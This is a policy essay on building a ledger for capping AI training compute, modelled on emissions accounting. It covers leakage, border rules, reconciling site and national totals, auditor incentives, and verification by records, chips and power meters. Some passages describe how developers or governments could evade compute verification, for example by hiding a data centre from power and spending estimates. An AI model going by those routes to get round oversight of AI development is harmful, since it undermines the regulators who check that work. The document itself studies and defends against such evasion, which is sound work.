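Computing capacity could also leak through chip prices, as emissions do through fuel prices. If capped developers order 50,000 fewer chips and this leads developers outside the cap to buy 40,000 more, 80% of the reduction has leaked, even though no capped company has relocated. This would matter most when chips are scarce, because buyers outside the cap would be waiting for them. Capped companies might instead keep buying the chips and use them to serve customers.

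An average leakage rate can also hide the worst case. If capped developers cut 20 units of training and 6 of them move abroad, the leakage rate is 30%, which would be tolerable for carbon. But if all 6 units belong to a single training run, the agreement may have failed to stop the one model it was meant to prevent. The best protection is to include the countries that could host such a run. In one model Chen and colleagues describe, leakage through trade fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's efforts.

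### If Y leaves the agreement

Suppose Y leaves at the end of August. By then, D has used 4 of its 6 units at the rented site under inspection, and it uses the other 2 without inspection by December. Under a territorial rule, those 2 units would drop out of the accounts. D's total would fall from 8 to 6, below its limit of 7, even though it had trained as planned.

If D's home country X counts all training that D directs, wherever it takes place, D still owes allowances for all 8 units. The size of the last part is hard to prove. X's officials can't visit the site, but the cloud company C also has its headquarters in X, so X can demand C's logs and invoices and compare them with D's records.

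If the records are missing or don't agree, X could use a default value, as the EU does for steel. It might assume that the chips ran at 60% of peak speed instead of the usual 40%:

| | Units with good records | Units with the default |
|---|---|---|
| D's own site in X | 2 | 2 |
| Rented site, January to August | 4 | 4 |
| Rented site, September to December | 2 | 3 |
| D's total | 8 | 9 |

The extra unit gives D a reason to keep good records, or to move its training back to a country that allows inspections.

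This would not stop other developers from using the site. Suppose D cuts its rental by 1 unit to meet its limit, and C rents the chips to G, a developer based in Y, which trains 0.8 units more than it otherwise would have. The leakage rate is then 80%. X can't count G's training as D's, but it has authority over C. It could make C hold allowances for any customer whose home country is outside the agreement, or forbid the rental. Either rule would push G towards a cloud company from outside the agreement, so both would work best if most large cloud companies had their headquarters in member countries.

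### When training becomes inference

If a cap covers only training, compute can leak within the same data centre when a developer trains less but uses more compute to run its models. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that laws based on training compute do not account for this. He gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses more compute on each answer. The numbers are illustrative, and the trade-off varies a lot between tasks.

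Suppose a developer saves 0.99 units of training compute this way, but the smaller model needs an extra 10^15 FLOP for each answer. After 99 billion answers, the extra compute equals the saving. A popular chatbot might reach that number fairly quickly, but a developer that wanted a million very good answers for its own research would use only a tiny fraction of the saving. The shift is therefore most attractive for private use, which is hardest for outsiders to see.

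A ledger should record inference even if the cap doesn't cover it, with separate totals for outside customers and for the developer's own use. If D's training fell by 1 unit while its internal inference rose by 0.8, the regulator could ask why and then limit internal inference too. Ansari finds that cloud companies already have the technical basis for most of the tools such rules would need, but rates none of the tools adequate against a government determined to evade them.

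### A border rule for models

X could also require allowances for foreign models sold in its market. Suppose G trains a model in Y with 4 units and wants to sell access to it in X. Under a rule like CBAM, G or its distributor would first have to surrender allowances for 4 units, leaving fewer for developers inside the cap. If another country's cap had already counted the training, X would require no allowances, much as the EU deducts a carbon price paid abroad.

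Steel importers pay for each tonne, but dividing a model's training among its users would make little sense because one customer in X can benefit from all 4 units. The whole amount should therefore fall due when the model first goes on sale, and member countries should use a shared register to avoid charging for it twice.

G would need an independent check of its training records. Without one, X could estimate the compute from the model's abilities by assuming G was as inefficient as the least efficient developer of a comparable model, then adding a margin. G might still offer X only a small model and keep its largest one for customers elsewhere, just as a steelmaker might send its cleanest steel to Europe. If the small model was trained using the large one, the declaration would have to include the compute used to train the large one. G could also sell the model inside a finished product,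 such as a coding tool, so the rule would have to cover such products from the start.

Customs officers can hold a shipment of steel at a port, but they can't hold a model that runs in Y and answers questions from users in X over the internet. X could enforce the rule through the companies that host the model, process payments for it or use it in their business. It would have little power over individuals who downloaded the weights for free.

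The rule would take away much of the commercial advantage of training outside the cap, at least for developers that need customers in X. The larger the market inside the agreement, the more developers the rule would affect. It would do nothing about a model that a foreign government or company trained only for its own use, because that model would never cross the border.

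## Reconciling site, company and national totals

Germany's plants in the EU ETS emitted about 273 million tonnes of CO2e in 2024, while the whole country emitted about 649 million. Most of the gap comes from cars, farms and household boilers, which the plants' reports leave out. But plant reports and the national inventory can disagree even within one industry, and someone then has to find out whether reporting rules explain the difference or emissions are missing.

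### Why plant reports don't add up to an inventory

Five differences in the rules explain much of the mismatch:

| Difference | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | A factory has boilers of 15 megawatts, below the ETS limit of 20 | Only the inventory counts its emissions |
| Sector categories | A cement works burns fuel and heats limestone | The plant reports one total, which the inventory splits between two sectors |
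| Biomass | A power station burns wood that fails the EU's sustainability rules | The ETS counts the carbon dioxide at the plant, while inventories count the lost carbon where the trees grew |
| Carbon passed on | An ammonia plant's carbon dioxide goes into urea fertiliser | The ETS counts it at the plant, while inventories count it where farmers spread the fertiliser |
| Emission factors | A power station analyses its own gas | The inventory may use a national average instead |

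A plant can appear to emit more than the national total for its industry when the national inventory splits its emissions between categories. Suppose a country's only cement works emits 800,000 tonnes, of which 480,000 come from the limestone and 320,000 from the fuel. The inventory lists the limestone emissions under cement production and the fuel emissions under energy, so the plant's reported total is 167% of the national figure for cement production.

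Differences in emission factors usually matter less. If a power station's own analysis of its gas gives 55.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule instead of the standard 56.1, its reported emissions are about 1% lower.

### The comparison that EU countries have to make

EU governments must compare verified ETS emissions with their inventories every year. A 2020 regulation sets out the form, which lists both figures for each category, the ratio between them and any comments.

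Suppose a country's inventory shows 50 million tonnes from power stations and heating plants, and the plants' verified ETS reports add up to 47.5 million, or 95% of that. Of the 2.5 million tonne difference, 1.6 million came from plants too small for the ETS, and 0.4 million is methane and nitrous oxide from burning fuel, which the ETS doesn't count. That leaves 0.5 million tonnes, or 1% of the inventory figure, for officials to investigate.

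Governments often use the ETS reports to compile these parts of the inventory, so a ratio close to 100% is only limited evidence that the figures are accurate. If a plant under-reports, both figures will be too low by the same amount.

Fuel statistics provide a more independent check. A government adds up the fuel the country produced and imported, subtracts exports and additions to stocks, and calculates how much carbon dioxide the rest would release. According to the IPCC's guidelines, the result should be within about 5% of the sector-by-sector total. A compute ledger could include the same check for chips, adding those produced or imported and subtracting those exported or scrapped.

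### Two American accounts, one of them in doubt

The United States also keeps a plant-level account, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, separate from its national inventory. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, writes that the program has about 8,200 reporters and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used their data to compile the inventory.

Adding up all the reports would count some emissions twice. The compliance firm J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) explains that the programme covers both plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year and suppliers whose fuels or gases would release that much. If a supplier sells gas to a power station that emits 561,000 tonnes by burning it, both companies report those tonnes. A comparison with the inventory therefore has to start with the direct emitters alone. In 2022, they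 reported about 2.7 billion tonnes, while the inventory total was about 6.3 billion. That year, the plant reports also used a global warming potential of 25 for methane, while the inventory used 28.

A new measurement method can also change reported emissions a lot. In 2024, EPA tightened the rules for methane from oil and gas sites. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, quotes one consultant who expected some companies' reported methane to rise four- to tenfold and another who expected an increase of about 16%. The gas producer EQT cited the new rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. Anyone comparing those reports with an inventory that still used the old method would find a large gap even if no site had leaked more gas.

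In September 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end the programme's reporting requirements for 46 categories of sources, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Local gas distributors would stop reporting permanently, and the rest of the oil and gas industry would stop until 2034. The proposal would not require any industry to submit data for 2025 (EPA, 2025).

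EPA still hasn't made a final decision, but it has twice postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports. In February 2026, it moved the deadline from March to October, and on 8 October it extended it to 10 March 2027 and invited comments on the second extension (EPA, 2026). The programme therefore remains in force, but its latest data are a year late.

Many oil and gas companies have asked EPA to keep the programme, while lobbying to weaken the methane rule. Some states are expanding their own reporting, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond describes in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. State reports could replace some of the federal data, although different thresholds and methods would make them harder to add up. Losing the federal programme would probably matter most for methane and industrial gases, because fuel statistics are a good guide only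 to carbon dioxide.

A compute treaty should require site reporting separately from national totals. If it required only the totals, a government could stop collecting site data and still submit a total that nobody could check.

### Why company totals stay outside the comparison

Hardly anyone reconciles company carbon accounts with plant reports or national inventories. A multinational's total covers sites in many countries, sometimes for a financial year that ends in June, and depends on which boundary rule the company chose. Its scope 2 and 3 figures include emissions from other companies' sites. To reconcile the figures, someone would have to obtain a list of the company's plants, its share of each and their emissions, and then remove everything else from the total. Governments don't need the result for their inventories, and investors rarely ask for it.

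The US programme requires each plant to name its American parent companies and their ownership shares, so anyone can add up a company's share of direct emissions from its large American plants. This total leaves out the company's small sites and its plants abroad.

A compute ledger could avoid most of this work if every entry named the site, the country and the company that directed the job. In the running example, the entries form a small grid:

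| Site | D directs | C directs | Site total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's own site, in X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rented site, in Y | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Joint venture, in Y | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Company total | 8 | 5 | 13 |

If D's annual report listed 7 units instead of 8, the company totals would add up to 12 while the site totals still added up to 13, and the regulator would know to check D's figures. But the regulator needs an estimate from outside the ledger to find a site that nobody has entered.

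### Explaining a gap of one unit in Y

Suppose the sites in Y report 11 units of 10^26 FLOP each for a year in which the computing equipment in Y's AI data centres used 1,224 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, about 8,000 H100s perform one unit in a year. Epoch AI allows 1,453 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a unit takes about 102 GWh. The estimate from electricity use is therefore 12 units.

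The regulator first has to make sure both figures cover the same thing. Electricity meters don't measure training and inference separately, so the comparison should cover all AI computing, though in this example all of that computing is training. Both figures should also cover the same months and kinds of chip, and leave out power for cooling.

The next step is to list the known differences, preferably before anyone sees the size of the gap. Otherwise it is too easy to keep adding explanations until the gap disappears. The regulator then estimates each difference from separate evidence:

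- Chip dealers' records show 2,400 H100s at sites too small to report. At the usual utilisation, they would perform 0.3 units.
- Logs show that chips used 20 GWh while switched on but idle, equal to 0.2 units.
- Tests at the two large sites show that a unit takes 104 GWh there, not 102. Over 11 units, the extra 22 GWh accounts for another 0.2 units.

| | Units | Was it computation? |
|---|---|---|
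| Small sites | 0.3 | Yes |
| Idle chips | 0.2 | No |
| Conversion error | 0.2 | No |
| Unexplained | 0.3 | Unknown |
| Total gap | 1.0 | |

Y's actual total is therefore between 11.3 units, if none of the unexplained part was computation, and 11.6, if all of it was. The regulator should add the small sites' 0.3 units to Y's account and keep the unexplained 0.3 on a separate line while it investigates.

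The last 0.3 units may not exist. If the 102 GWh figure could be off by 5% either way, the estimate of 12 units could be off by 0.6, twice the unexplained amount. But 0.3 units is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the AI Act's threshold, so the regulator can't ignore it.

Breaking the gap down by place and month may help identify its cause. A conversion error should affect similar sites in similar proportions, whereas a hidden data centre would add to the electricity use at one grid connection. If nearly all the unexplained electricity passes through a single substation, inspectors should start there.

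The site reports could be incomplete even if the two figures agreed. If the chips in Y used less power than the regulator assumed, the electricity estimate might be 11 even though a hidden site had performed another unit. The regulator should therefore work through the same list when the gap is zero.

### OpenAI's compute by power and by spending

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity in two ways, from power and from spending, which allows a similar comparison without access to any site. The power method uses Nvidia's sales to estimate the mix of chips. The spending method divides the estimated year-end rate of spending by the price of chip time.

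At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year. By the spending method, that would pay for about 209,000 H100e running all year (8,760 hours) at $1.95 per H100e-hour, or about 163,000 at $2.50.

For OpenAI, the two methods give these results, with the ranges that Epoch thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true figure:

| End of year | From power (H100e) | From spending (H100e) |
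|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The power range is wide partly because Epoch sees a 10% chance that OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts describes whole buildings instead of just the computing equipment. Epoch also allows for rounding and for the delay between Nvidia selling a chip and OpenAI using it. The spending range is even wider because a year's bill is weak evidence of how fast spending grew within the year.

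The 2024 ranges overlap so much that the gap between the two estimates is not evidence of hidden compute. The estimates agree more closely at the end of 2025, which is encouraging, but errors that cancel out could also produce that agreement.

These ranges limit what a regulator could detect. Suppose OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 but declared less. Its declaration would fall below the power range only if it left out more than 490,000 H100e, or 28% of the total. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, that many chips could perform about 61 units a year, ten times D's largest run. If the errors in the two methods were independent, combining them would reduce the smallest detectable omission to roughly 20%, or more than 40 units a year.

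Even that is optimistic if someone is deliberately hiding a site. OpenAI could leave the site out of its power figure and have another company pay the bill, and then neither estimate would include it. Checks like these are much better at finding honest accounting errors than well-planned deception.

Anthropic's figures agree less well. It reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet according to an OpenAI memo, it had about three quarters of OpenAI's data-centre capacity at the end of the year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. The two companies' cloud bills may also cover different things, and OpenAI's estimate of a rival's capacity could be biased. A regulator could settle most of these questions by asking for monthly invoices and a list of chips.

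### Checking company totals against chip sales

Company totals should also fit within the world's stock of chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. OpenAI, which mainly uses Nvidia chips, had 1.74 million, or about 13% of that. The comparison rules out a greatly inflated figure for OpenAI, but it can't show whether the figure is complete, because other users could have all the remaining chips.

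The sales total is itself an estimate. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue from each type of chip by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive has also given round figures for shipments outside China up to October 2025, so it is possible to compare the two. The last row of the table converts them to H100e, counting each Blackwell as 2.53:

| | Epoch's model | Nvidia's figures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
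| Hopper chips (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4.0 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3.0 million | −15% |
| All these chips | 6.84 million | 7.0 million | −2% |
| H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The chip totals agree well only because the errors for the two generations partly cancel out. Epoch may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. The gap is almost 0.9 million H100e, about half of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch reasonably leaves it unresolved because it aims to estimate the whole market. A regulator would have to resolve it, but could require Nvidia to report the number of chips it shipped, which would remove the need to guess prices.

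Dividing the chips among their owners adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates of how much each large company buys and adjusts them to fit what Nvidia discloses. For example, it raised the estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 from about 11% to 13%, because Meta's investment had grown quickly. It puts chips that it can't assign to a major owner in a category called "Other".

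With the "Other" category included, the owners' totals always add up to the world total, so the addition can't reveal an error. If Epoch's figure for Meta were 100,000 chips too low, "Other" would simply be 100,000 too high. Epoch also doesn't separately estimate how many chips smugglers have taken into China. A ledger would have to divide "Other" into chips held by identified small owners, chips in storage or transit, scrapped chips, and chips that nobody can trace, which are the only ones inspectors would still have to find.

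## Verifying the accounts

When a plant under-reports its emissions, its own total and the national inventory can fall by the same amount, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Someone has to examine the evidence behind the figures. Private verifiers do this for plants in the EU Emissions Trading System, and experts from other countries do it for national inventories. Scientists can also check some totals by measuring gases in the air. A compute ledger could have auditors and foreign reviewers too, but scientists couldn't check its totals by measuring the air, because computation leaves no trace there.

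### How the EU checks a plant

Each plant's emissions report is due by 31 March, together with a verifier's opinion. The verifier is a firm that the operator chooses and pays. A national accreditation body approves verifiers and can suspend them.

The European Union (2025) prescribes the verifier's work in detail. Before accepting a contract, the verifier assesses the risks and decides how much time it needs. The contract must let it charge for extra time if it finds problems, so it doesn't lose money by looking further. It traces the reported figures back to their original sources, repeats calculations and compares the data with outside records. It also visits the site to examine the instruments, interview staff and look for emission sources missing from the monitoring plan. Someone who took no part in this work reviews it before the verifier gives its opinion.

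The verifier must reach "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that the report contains no material misstatement. An error is normally material if it exceeds 5% of reported emissions, or 2% at plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes. For the power station that emits 561,000 tonnes, the limit is about 11,200 tonnes, worth roughly €900,000 at €80 an allowance. The operator must correct every misstatement the verifier points out, even those below the limit, so the limit applies only to errors that remain uncorrected. The verifier may also treat a smaller error as material if the circumstances justify it.

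In 2024, authorities had to estimate emissions conservatively for 62 installations that lacked an acceptable report, according to the European Commission (2025). An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing tonne and still owes the missing allowances. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* adds that penalised operators are named publicly.

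In the 2024 cycle, operators responsible for over 99% of emissions met their obligations on time, and accreditation bodies suspended only one of the 94 verifiers they had approved for installations. A system with lax checks would produce similar figures, so rejected reports are more informative. European Commission tables show that authorities rejected 37 reports that verifiers had already checked. France rejected 30 of them, although it analysed only 30% of its reports in detail. Finland and the Netherlands analysed all of theirs and rejected none. France may have stricter officials or worse reports.

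The penalty also works only if governments collect it. OPIS's *EU Commission Failing to Enforce EU ETS Non-Compliance Penalties, FoIs Show* describes a Hungarian power plant that didn't pay for 4.15 million tonnes of emissions and a Czech steelworks that didn't pay for 1.3 million. At €100 a tonne, the fines alone would be €545 million. Documents OPIS obtained suggest the Commission did little to press the two governments. The steelworks, Liberty Ostrava, became insolvent in 2024, and a fine has little effect on a company that can't pay it. A compute regulator could avoid this by requiring developers to hold allowances before they start a large run.

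### Who should pay the verifier

A verifier that the operator pays has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. Accreditation and official checks reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report pollution as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

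The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. But a regulator could easily copy all of the changes for compute by charging every developer a fee, choosing the auditors itself and sending a second team to recheck some of the work.

### How Kyoto checked countries

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a team of experts from other countries reviewed each industrialised country's inventory every year. The UN's climate secretariat chose the team, so the country under review did not hire or pay its reviewers. If they found a problem, the country could explain it or send better figures. If it did neither, the team could replace the faulty figure with its own.

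These adjustments were deliberately unfavourable to the country. The team multiplied its estimate of current emissions by a factor that rose with the uncertainty, to a maximum of nearly 1.4. For example, if a country had no usable figure for emissions from its dairy cows, and the team estimated 3.36 million tonnes and applied a factor of 1.12, the inventory would show 3.76 million tonnes. The team adjusted base-year estimates downwards, because a low base year made the target harder to meet. The rule was meant to make countries send better figures before an adjustment was applied, and they usually did. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement can recommend improvements but can't replace a country's figures.

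Unresolved problems went to a compliance committee, whose enforcement branch could suspend a country from trading Kyoto units. In April 2008 it suspended Greece, where responsibility for the inventory had passed from one institution to another and the new arrangements weren't working properly. Greece repaired its system and regained its rights that November. The branch later suspended Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania for inventory problems too.

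Canada was a harder test because it exceeded its emissions target, emitting about 3.5 billion tonnes in 2008–2012 when it was allowed about 2.8 billion. For every excess tonne, a country lost 1.3 tonnes from its next budget, so Canada stood to lose about 0.9 billion tonnes. Its environment minister said that buying enough units to comply would cost C$14 billion. In December 2011, Canada gave the required year's notice that it was leaving the protocol, and its withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the period ended.

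The committee could make a country fix its bookkeeping, which cost little, but it couldn't make one pay billions. Deducting the penalty from a future budget was an especially weak measure, because a country could avoid it by refusing to accept another budget. In a compute treaty, the consequences should take effect while the country still wants something from the other members, such as new chips or access to their cloud companies.

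### What scientists found in the air

Researchers can estimate a region's emissions without its government's help. Instruments at a few stations record how the concentration of a gas changes from hour to hour, and researchers use a weather model to trace where the air had been over the previous days. They then work out which pattern of emissions best explains the readings.

The method's best-known success concerns CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, and reported production was close to zero. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. CFC-11 is a powerful greenhouse gas. With the GWP of 4,660 in the IPCC's fifth assessment, the increase equals about 60 million tonnes of CO2e a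 year.

A year later, Matt Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. By then, investigators and journalists had found foam factories there that used the gas. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions of the gas had fallen to about their earlier level.

Conditions for detecting a violation were unusually favourable. CFC-11 has no natural sources and reported production was almost zero, so a sustained rise in emissions almost certainly meant a violation. Even so, investigators took about six years to expose it, and they couldn't locate all of it from the stations' measurements.

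Atmospheric checks can find honest errors too, including ones that make a country look worse than it is. In 2016, Daniel Say and colleagues found that by 2010 Britain's inventory showed almost twice as much HFC-134a, a coolant used in car air conditioning, as the measurements implied. The gap of about 3.9 million tonnes of CO2e probably came from an assumption about how often garages refill the coolant. Stephan Henne and colleagues estimated Swiss methane emissions at 196,000 ± 18,000 tonnes a year, compared with 206,000 ± 33,000 in the inventory. This supports the Swiss total but can't rule out an error of a few per cent.

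### Falsified coal tests in China

China's national carbon market opened in 2021 and at first covered only power plants. To calculate its emissions, a plant needed to know how much carbon its coal contained. A plant without laboratory tests had to use a default of 33.56 tonnes of carbon per terajoule, which was set about 30% above the usual figure for ordinary coal to encourage testing.

The default also made a low test result valuable. For a plant that burned 10,000 terajoules of coal, the default gave emissions of 1.23 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a test result of 26 tonnes of carbon per terajoule gave 0.95 million. At 50 yuan a tonne, close to the market price at the time, the difference was worth nearly 14 million yuan.

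In March 2022, China's environment ministry publicly named four firms that had falsified data or done careless work. The problems it listed included altered test reports, fake coal samples and verification reports with plainly wrong conclusions. Provincial governments generally paid for verification, but this did not prevent these problems because the verifiers still relied on test results from laboratories and consultants that the plants paid. China has since barred firms from both preparing and reviewing emissions reports in the same province.

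High defaults are still a good idea, but they tempt developers to invent data rather than leave it out. If a compute ledger assumed 60% utilisation for any site without measurements, a measurement of 40% would cut the site's reported total by a third. The regulator should therefore check most carefully the measurements that most reduce the reported total, and the developer shouldn't choose who takes them.

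### Credits for producing more waste gas

Accurate measurement doesn't fix a scheme that rewards the wrong thing. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas with a GWP of 11,700 under the Kyoto Protocol's original values. The Clean Development Mechanism gave factories credits for destroying HFC-23. Destruction cost well under €1 per tonne of CO2e, while a credit could sell for more than €10.

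Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and sells its credits at €10 each:

| HFC-23 produced, as a share of refrigerant | HFC-23 destroyed (t) | Credits | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 150 | 1.76 million | €17.6 million |
| 3% | 300 | 3.51 million | €35.1 million |

The factory earns twice as much by running its process badly. The mechanism's rules reduced this incentive by limiting how much waste gas could earn credits, but a similar Kyoto scheme in Russia removed such safeguards. In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that every Russian project destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another industrial gas, had raised its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the extra gas.

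The factories did destroy the HFC-23, so a verifier could have measured every tonne correctly. But the credits were based on a false estimate of how much gas the factories would have produced without them. The EU stopped accepting credits from HFC-23 projects in 2013. A compute scheme that gave developers credits for cancelling training runs would have the same fault, because it would reward them for planning runs they didn't want.

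### Verified compute allocation disclosures

For AI companies, the nearest thing to a full verification system is Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal for verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). A company would keep a database of jobs that lists the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible for each one. It would also keep the code and datasets for research jobs, and record the model and number of tokens for jobs that run a finished model. It would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit and estimate how much of its compute was idle. AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs by purpose.

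The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. The disclosure also covers the methods, the estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. An example from Dean and Larsen shows a company before and after it moves compute away from "capabilities" work, which makes models more capable:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
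|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Classification would cause the most argument. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it helps capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard. As a safeguard, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as other research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. A cap on training needs an easier distinction, between training a model and running it, but synthetic data and reinforcement learning would cause similar disputes.

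The disclosures would be more credible if false ones had legal consequences. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires from large AI developers, then moving to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves, much as the threat of a fine makes a plant's owner careful.

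They don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to look for weaknesses in it. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies did so. Nobody has yet tested this at a working AI company. In a second version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

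The 6% error isn't directly comparable with the EU's 5% materiality limit for smaller plants. The EU's limit applies to errors left in an account after the verifier has checked it, whereas Dean and Larsen's estimate is meant to hold even when a company is trying to mislead the auditor. Keeping the error to 6% under those conditions would be a considerable achievement, but whether it would be enough depends on the rule. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities work might be using 21%. An error of that size would weaken a 15% cap, but the account would still show a large change from the 66% in the example.

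Six percent is too much for a limit on single runs. Six percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 104,000 H100e. Running at 40% of its 16-bit speed, that hardware could perform about 13 units a year, more than twice developer D's largest run.

The proposal leaves open who would choose and pay the auditors. Lifland would ideally like them to have government support, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that governments should also assign them and recheck their work. China's experience also suggests that a firm that helps a company classify its jobs shouldn't audit the result.

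### What records, chips and power meters can confirm

The laws that now use compute thresholds don't have even this much checking. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. (The US reporting rules came from an executive order that the government revoked in January 2025.)

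Ansari rates several possible sources of evidence, and the table adds inspections, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine at length:

| Evidence | What it could confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Which customer used which chips, and for how long | Usable now, one provider at a time |
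| Inspections and chip inventories | How many chips a declared site holds | Possible now, if the host country lets inspectors in |
| Power meters | Roughly how much computing a site did | Usable now as a coarse check |
| Secure counters in the chips | How many operations the chips performed | Needs years of development |

None of the first three reliably shows what the chips were doing. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only at cooperative sites. Nobody has systematically tested it against companies that want to defeat it. No published study has measured how often other computing would look like training from power data alone.

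Counters on the chips would measure compute more directly. H100s already count operations, but manufacturers built those counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A cap that starts sooner will have to rely on people and paperwork for verification.

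The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that regulators can verify today or soon. That seems right for the amount at a declared site, but it holds for allocation mainly where the company cooperates. Scher and Thiergart, who consider determined governments as well as companies, conclude that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, agrees in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (LessWrong, December 2026) that the technical tools aren't ready. David expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites watching them. Better tools would allow some of them to restart.

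Inspectors can rule out a large training run without understanding every job. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a site keeps a register of its chips' work, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. For example, they might repeat part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. The site then shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation.

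The joint venture in the running example performs 5 units a year, which takes about 40,000 H100s and 350 million chip-hours. Suppose inspectors confirm 340 million of those chip-hours. Even if the other 10 million all went into training at 60% of the chips' 16-bit speed, they would amount to only 0.2 units, which is twice the AI Act's threshold but far below a limit of 5 units per run. The inspectors would then have to add up the unconfirmed chip-hours at every other site that could have contributed to the same run.

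### What could take the atmosphere's place

Montzka's team found the extra CFC-11 without knowing who had made it, because all the gas ended up in the same atmosphere. For compute, the best substitute for measuring the atmosphere is probably tracking the chip supply. Inspectors could count new chips at the few factories that make them and later ask where each one went. Scher and Thiergart also expect this to work better than searching for secret data centres. A missing chip would in itself be a warning, much as the rise in CFC-11 was.

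Counting chips at the factory would be a weaker check on compute ledgers than atmospheric measurements are on emissions accounts, because it depends on access to factories and their records, which a government can refuse. Chips made before the count began would also need a separate inventory.

Outside estimates are a useful supplement, but those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* rely partly on what developers disclose. Epoch AI also warns that its chip ownership figures are no substitute for the paid industry research that it can't see in full.

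People are another independent source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work and could test many kinds of claim. In the CFC-11 case, the air measurements identified a region, but investigators had to talk to people in the foam trade to find factories. A compute treaty could require every member to protect employees who report an unregistered site.

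### How much to publish

Outsiders can check an account only if they can see it. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-3 model had 175 billion weights and had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Anyone could multiply these figures together, and then by six, to estimate the training compute at 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* mentions this period of openness, which included detailed research from Google in 2022, and urges AI company employees to press for its return.

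Companies now have commercial reasons to keep such figures secret. Rivals learn little from a cement works' emissions, but they may be able to infer a developer's plans from the size and timing of a training run. Some of the confidential information also belongs to customers. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, companies would keep no transcripts for customers who had been promised that their data wouldn't be stored, so an auditor would know how many tokens those customers' jobs processed but couldn't read them.

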